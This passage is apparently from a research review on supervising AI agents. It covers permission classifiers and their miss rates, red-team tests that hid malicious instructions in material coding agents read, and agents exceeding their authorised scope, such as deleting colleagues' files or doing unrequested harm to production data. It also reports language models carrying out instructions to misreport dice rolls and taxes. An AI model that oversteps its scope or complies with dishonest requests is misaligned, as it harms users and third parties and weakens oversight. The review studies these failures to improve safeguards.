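The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent may not hold for people and software in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, against kinds of danger for which it had already written rules. The testers weren't guarding their own systems, and an engineer whose production database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the software blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

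### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic had published figures for both kinds of error in March 2026, for an earlier version of the classifier. It took harmless actions from its own employees' work, and dangerous ones from two sets: 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. It gave results for the classifier's cautious first stage alone and for both stages together:

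| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the counting example with 31,200 actions, the first stage alone would raise about 2,650 false alarms, and both stages together about 125. The second stage makes the check usable at that scale, but it is uncertain how many more dangerous actions it lets through. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

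Most of those misses came from misreading the user's consent, not from overlooking the danger, so a classifier that was better at recognising dangerous commands would still make them. The person who made the request could often settle the matter at once by saying what they meant. The August experiment hardly tested this advantage, since the commands were plainly dangerous and the testers had no project of their own. The March set favours human reviewers, since some of its 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action and so had already caught the problem.

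Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The August results are compatible with this, but they suggest that few people review that carefully, at least when the work isn't theirs. Anthropic's usage data, which show people approving 97 per cent of prompts, also suggest that careful review is rare.

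Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, since the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

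### Requests that leave something out

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope when requests deliberately left that scope unclear. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent to a different kind of task rather than to a mistake in that figure.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to find out why such requests are so hard. They ran the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code with their built-in checkers, which approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of out-of-scope actions respectively and blocked 37, 10 and 31 per cent of allowed ones. Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers therefore blocked allowed actions slightly more often than out-of-scope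 ones, though the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three checkers.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose files. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Neither an automated checker nor a hired reviewer can enforce a rule that nobody has stated, though the user may well have known it.

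Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Allowed actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

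The figures for the original requests differ from those in the first run because the checkers can give different results for the same action. Across three runs, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions. A firm that cites the check as proof that an action was acceptable is therefore relying partly on chance.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing sentence. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger checker approved at least as many out-of-scope actions as the original. In Claude Code, the number approved fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage, which the product treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in a separate set, up from 23.

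More information about the files and jobs involved didn't help by itself either. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps a checker only if it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions using the same procedure, and the models missed around 60 per cent of violations whether or not they saw this information. When the request stated the limits, the miss rate fell to 9 per cent without the extra information and 1 per cent with it.

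Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76, mostly because it rated their effects as small or reversible. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake Anthropic described, in which the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred consent. A fixed rule blocking every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16.

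The sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When they redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Telling the agent its limits was therefore more effective than improving the checker. But Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the answer key, so each one was correct and complete. An office manager who has to think of the limits beforehand will forget some.

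People also disagree about where the limits lie. The reviewers in Turan's study agreed only moderately on which of 125 coding actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the misses counted against a person or a program may therefore be disagreements with whoever wrote the answer key.

### Asking people less often

If people miss dangerous actions because they get too many prompts, fewer prompts should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

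Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants approved every action. Others saw only the ten that a language model had escalated to them. The rest wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
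| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model escalates some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Showing people fewer prompts did not improve detection. When the model chose the prompts, people spent about 12 seconds on each one instead of 8, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group.

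The standing rules did worst because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked only unrequested actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Yan recruited extra people for this group late in the study, but the result held without them. Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

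These approvals may not all have been failures. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a person who approves an extra action has arguably expanded the task, whereas a program's approval would only be a guess at what the person wants. The purchases were also imaginary, so nobody lost $25 by approving one. And a session of 18 actions, which took people about two minutes to supervise, is too short to show how fewer prompts would affect someone who approves hundreds a day.

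### Showing people more

Prompts may fail because they contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 that involved prompts showing a command but not its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file into which it copied the full invoice rows several steps earlier. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request itself shows no sign of a problem.

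Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. They used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
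| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This is the clearest evidence that a better prompt can make people better reviewers. Most of the gain came from giving them the facts. The new arrangement may have added something over the plain log, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. That is a bad sign for delegation chains, where the evidence may be several handoffs away.

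The improvement also requires more review time. In the counting example, reviewing 31,200 actions would take about 140 hours with the short description and nearly 290 with the best screen.

Hossain and colleagues built a program to supply the facts for that screen. It records where each file's contents came from and compares every outgoing action with the user's restrictions. In a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. The volunteers saw different cases, so these results don't directly compare the program with people.

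When parts of the record were missing, the program detected 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69 with a complete record. It also blocked so many actions for lack of evidence that agents finished only 77 per cent of their legitimate tasks. Records of a chain that crosses several firms would often have such gaps.

### Reviewing finished work

Per-action approval is less common outside coding. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant practice, where the agent works from start to finish and the user then inspects the result. This avoids constant interruptions, but the user has to find errors in something that looks complete.

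*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an agent to write short Python programs. Each person had six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automated tests that came with the task. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

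They left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. But they checked something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In 5 of those 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and resolved two more by other routes.

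The right test for the billing program was a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or telling the agent to check its own code, might not have revealed the defect. Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent.

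An automated check can thus make human review worse if people take a pass to mean more than it does. Seeing tests fail had the opposite effect. When a task with failing tests came right before one with a silent defect, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came between the two, they resolved 1 of 11. The last group had only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best.

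*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, with 12 people each, that tried to help people review an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

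The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, the worst result, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, the best. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that each step went right, which is a problem for a manager who hopes to approve plans and leave the rest to the agents.

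For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record. Participants' judgements were right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for the old display. The reported figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A firm that saw the faster reviews and higher confidence might wrongly conclude that its oversight had improved.

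### Rare dangers and longer chains

People did much better in the small experiments than in Anthropic's. They caught roughly 40 to 75 per cent of the problems in the studies by Yan, Hossain, Dissanayake, Grunde-McLaughlin and their colleagues, compared with 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, most notably in how common the problems were. Between a third and two thirds of what people reviewed in the small experiments was bad, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous prompt in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues warn that where violations are rare, habit becomes the main risk. Real work is closer to Anthropic's conditions, and problems are usually even rarer.

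This gives some support to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposal to plant errors among real requests so that reviewers see errors more often. But if the effect of a visible failure fades after one correct task, a firm would have to plant errors very often, and the reviewer would spend much of the day on fake requests.

None of these experiments put a person in charge of a chain in which agents delegate to further agents. Their results on single actions may overstate how well both human and automated reviewers would do in such a chain. The user of a coding agent made the request and can remember what it was meant to cover. Someone who approves a payment at depth 4 may know neither the office manager nor the original instruction, and so be no better able than the software to tell whether "reputable" was supposed to rule out a supplier founded last week. Passing the manager's limits down the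 chain in writing would help both the person and the software, but so far Yang and colleagues have tested stated limits only on agents that received them directly.

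## Experiments on conduct and blame when people delegate

Checks on an agent's actions don't cover the person who gave the instruction. People who delegate a task may ask for things they wouldn't do themselves, and others may judge them more leniently when the task goes wrong. Economists and psychologists have tested both possibilities with short games and written scenarios, mostly with a single intermediary.

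### Vague instructions and dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some participants had to write a rule for each number on the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 5". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional, and about half of those who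 had the option took it. The results were nearly the same:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program that followed their rules | about 75% |
| Through a program that they trained with examples | about 50% |
| Through a program that they gave a goal | about 15% |

Participants who set a goal can ask for profit without telling the program to lie, while those who write rules have to spell out the lie. But honesty also fell among participants who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected, so vague instructions can't fully explain the drop.

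The 15 per cent figure probably understates honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who moved it one position towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead. But a cheat could gain at most 25 cents and no victim was present, so the rates may not apply to a manager who could lose a job.

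An office manager's order to restock the supply room is also a goal. Managers have good reason to give goals, because they can't foresee every step. But a manager who asks only for the lowest price never has to say what the agents may do to get it.

Language models take instructions in ordinary prose, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no reliable difference between the two agents. There was a small difference in a version about tax, in which the money went to the Red Cross. People wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income on average, and a machine 82.9 per cent.

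The agents differed much more. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about fairness did less, and three of the four models usually still cheated in the die game when given one.

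Replacing people with software therefore removes a point at which someone might refuse. Suppose a dishonest request needs three agents in a row to comply. If each complies 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the request succeeds 6 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent if each complies 95 per cent of the time. Nobody in these experiments passed a request further down a chain, and real refusals might not be independent.

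### Choosing an agent who will do it

A principal can get bad conduct without asking for it by picking an agent who is known for it. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who shared the least, according to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

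Köbis and colleagues found the same tendency when they showed principals how various agents had reported die rolls. Principals preferred the dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A firm that keeps whichever negotiating agent gets the best prices, without asking how, may unintentionally choose one that lies to suppliers.

Delegation can also improve conduct. In a collective-risk game, members of a group pay into a common fund and may lose what they have kept if the fund falls short. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors* found that people acted more for the group's benefit when they played through artificial agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that delegation works as a commitment because people set their agent's behaviour beforehand and so can't react emotionally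 to what others do during the game. That would help when people are tempted to retaliate or give up halfway, but not in the die game, where they can plan the dishonesty from the start.

### Punishing the person who delegated

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who couldn't refuse it or pass it on. One of those other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the other players. A point was worth about $2.40, so A earned about $9.60 more from the unfair split than from the fair one.

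In a separate version, A could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

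A escaped more than two thirds of the punishment by delegating to a person, and about a third by delegating to a die. In the main version, 56 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could punish, which is good evidence that they did it to avoid blame. A players also earned the most by delegating. When another group of students played ten rounds, the losers did not start punishing delegators more, and the share of decisions that A players delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

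Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. They ask how much each person's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Let *p* be that probability before anyone acts, and *q* the probability that B chooses the unfair split if A delegates. When A delegates and B is unfair, the probability goes from *p* to *q* and then to 1. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the two shares of responsibility are

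A: (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

In the main version, 14 of the 36 groups ended with the unfair split, and 8 of the 20 B players who received the decision chose it. That makes *p* about 0.39 and *q* 0.40, so A's share of the responsibility under the formula is only 2 per cent. But A lost about a quarter of the points that punishers deducted from A and B. If the punishers had a realistic idea of how others would play, they held delegators more responsible than the formula implies. The formula still predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or on the players' intentions.

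In a longer chain, each handoff might raise the probability of harm only slightly, which would leave almost all the responsibility with whoever acts last. If an AI agent acts last, its share would depend largely on whether onlookers see it as more like player B or more like the die. The formula assigns no responsibility to chance, so if they see the agent as a die, the responsibility would fall on the people above it.

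An intermediary may shield a principal from punishment even when the intermediary has no real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which one player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take the $10 from an intermediary who then had nothing left to share. The recipient got nothing either way, but onlookers punished the player less for going through the intermediary.

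It is less clear that people use AI systems to avoid blame. In the economic games reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated between about a quarter and a half of their decisions to a language model, depending on the game. They delegated about as often when others couldn't see that they had ("opaque" delegation) as when others could ("transparent" delegation), at 55 and 51 per cent in one game and 28 and 24 per cent in another. Participants who wanted to blame the model should have preferred transparent delegation. Those who delegated also didn't have to write a justification for their decision, so some may have done it just to save effort.

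### Sharing control with a machine

When a firm combines an automated check with a human reviewer, both will sometimes miss the same dangerous action. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied a similar case in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

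People mostly blamed the driver who made a mistake, whether human or machine, but when both drivers made one, people blamed the machine less if its partner was human. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, the machine's blame score was 68 when it shared control with another machine, 57.2 when its backup was a person, and 53.4 when it was the backup to a person, although it did the same thing in each case.

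The size of this effect varied a good deal. The human driver scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two experiments, but only 2.6 points higher in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who read text that looked like a newspaper article. Together, these results give some support to the worry that a reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, but less than the first two experiments would alone.

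People can still be blamed when they have no control. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier account of this research, reports that participants put some blame even on passengers in fully autonomous cars, perhaps because the passengers had chosen to get in. The office manager, who chose to use the agents, is in a similar position.

Other studies differ on whether people or machines get more blame. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. In several other studies cited in the paper, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. How the question is asked may matter, since asking about both parties at once invites a comparison.

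Observers seem to hold a reviewer less responsible when they are told how little the reviewer could do. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly. On a seven-point scale, the human reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when it made a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and reject, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's average rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Liu and Li changed the AI's abilities and the reviewer's authority together, so their results don't show which mattered more, and their surviving records don't document exactly how they assigned people to the three accounts. In a real inquiry, the forum may see only a log entry with the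 clerk's approval, and the clerk would have to prove how little they could do.

### Adding a second AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing a delegation chain. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a user whose AI system hacked bank accounts. In one version the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, while in another the user ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado then told 160 new participants that the system had two parts, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could give everyone a high score.

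| What the user asked for | Description of the AI | User | AI, or planning model | Acting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | One system | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| Money | Two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Hacking | One system | 86.8 | 47.5 | – |
| Hacking | Two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

Splitting the AI in two reduced blame by more than 40 per cent for the user who asked only for money, but made no significant difference for the user who ordered the crime. Participants also thought the user who asked only for money was less able to foresee the hacking. Their average rating fell from 42.4 to 17.9, although this user gave the same innocent instruction in both versions.

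This suggests that a longer chain protects people who give vague goals from blame, and vague goals also produced the most cheating in the die game. But Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for separate experiments, and the second group was several years older on average. The longer description of what the software did may also have drawn attention away from the user. Both parts of the software belonged to one product, and people might judge a chain of agents from different companies differently.

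Carro and Lagnado found a similar effect when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants judged the user less harshly, while their view of the AI hardly changed. A manager who can point to a careless vendor may therefore be blamed less, even if the manager's own precautions were no better.

### Why less blame need not mean less liability

Anyone can blame anyone, for any reason. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, and it depends on rules about duties, causes and contracts. The punishers in Zurich could take points from anyone they liked, but a court hearing a claim over the sham supplier has to base liability on a rule. That rule may make the firm liable even if everyone in the office blames the software. A contract might also oblige the vendor to refund the $1,900 while the finance director still blames the manager.

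None of these experiments measured liability. Liu and Li warn that their ratings aren't findings of formal legal liability. Their score also combines legal responsibility with blame and a duty to prevent errors, so it can't show whether participants would have distinguished between the three.

Blame can still influence liability where the law relies on ordinary judgement. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when driver and machine both fail, and think that safety standards may have to come from legislation instead. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense. The bias may be weaker in court, because jurors, unlike people answering an online questionnaire, hear evidence and a judge's instructions. If it persists there, a user who is sued will want to describe the system as a series of separate agents rather than the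 single product the victim will want to describe.

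## Usage data, audits and fieldwork on deployed agents

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on how people normally supervise their agents, which games and written scenarios can't show. Usage records, audits and fieldwork provide better evidence of this, but most of them concern coding, and several come from companies that sell agents.

### Approving actions and plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence.

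People evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, which gives some support to the idea that a manager should review the plans near the top of a chain and leave individual actions to software. But the 39 per cent figure is not evidence that people are good at finding dangers in plans, since someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

Many users have set the agent to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules gave standing permission to run arbitrary code, and auto mode drops rules of that kind. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. So even before Anthropic changed the default, many people were reviewing few of the agent's individual actions, although the product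 was built around that review.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a sub-agent's own permission setting has no effect if the main agent runs in auto mode or with prompts off. If somebody started the office's restocking chain with prompts off, the ordering agent would not ask before making a payment, even if the office had set it to ask every time.

### Harm in flagged sessions

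Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

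This comparison covers real projects, unlike the tester experiment, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the safety system flags 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all 24 harmful ones in each mode, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes are equally dangerous. The system could flag more auto mode sessions if it also flags those in which the classifier blocked a dangerous command, many of which end without harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

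Users also chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people who had turned it on may have been more experienced or doing safer work.

The grading model may also share the classifier's tendency to treat a vague request as consent. If so, it would count as requested some of the harms that the classifier missed, and leave them out of the 2.4 per cent. This would affect manual sessions less, because no classifier had already removed the harms that are easier to recognise as unrequested. The gap between the modes appeared at every severity level, so it doesn't depend on which severity threshold Anthropic chose, but that doesn't answer the other objections.

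### How supervision changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 that compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

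Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stopping it when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a person who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request and has less need to interrupt. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In 32 per cent of cases, people were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had what they needed. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

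The agent's own questions may matter more than users' interruptions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. This is a kind of review by exception in which the agent chooses what the user reviews. It works only if the agent recognises when it is unsure. Only 11 per cent of its questions were requests for approval, and it more often asked the user to choose between approaches.

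When agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on simple tasks, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

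### How long and how deep real chains are

Published usage studies count steps, actions or agents running at once, which are easier to measure than delegation depth. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. So few steps leave little room for a deep chain, though one step could be a handoff to another agent whose own steps the builder didn't count.

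Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand instead of letting the agent plan freely. The teams had accepted less capable agents in return for more control. Some used a model to judge the agent's output, but all of those teams also kept human reviewers. In two systems, the model sent doubtful cases to experts. The experts also checked a random sample of the cases the model was confident about, so the firm can find errors that its automated check misses.

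Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Newer figures from coding are higher. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly 40 actions.

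*87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a June 2026 study of GitHub Copilot by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois. In one week, 13.5 million sessions included 774.7 million tool calls, or about 57 per session. At 30 seconds per call, reviewing an average session would take a person nearly half an hour. The difference from Pan and colleagues' 2025 figure isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because they counted steps between interventions in many industries, while the Copilot figure counts all the tool calls in a coding session.

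Anthropic also estimated that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in its sessions, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This fits the approval data, in which people argue about plans but allow most actions. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Deep chains are probably more common in those sessions, because nobody has to wait for them to finish.

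In a month of data from Claude Code, Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84 per cent of users ran only one or two agents at a time, and 4.7 per cent ran four or more. The data don't show whether those agents created sub-agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counted sub-agents in test runs on long coding tasks. OpenAI's Codex peaked at one to three running at once, depending on the tasks, while Kimi Code averaged 67 sub-agents in one comparison, with about 37 open at once. How a product divides its work can therefore change the number of agents more than tenfold. The Claude Code handbook also describes workflows with hundreds of agents.

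None of this measures how many handoffs separate the principal from the agent that acts. The figures support the worry that agents take too many actions to review, but they don't show that deep chains are common. Some products prevent deep chains. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes five agents that can create sub-agents. One of them has a maximum depth and removes the delegation tools from any agent that reaches it. A firm that used this setting would know its maximum depth without measuring it.

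### What public documents reveal about controls

A firm choosing an agent can usually find out what the agent does more easily than how anyone would stop or correct it. Shi and DiFranzo, in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a control as clearly visible only if the document explained it in enough detail. A general promise of human review, for example, counted as partial unless the document made clear when the review would happen and for which actions.

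| | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only clear example of a way to contest an action came from general work on AI design, not from a description of a running agent.

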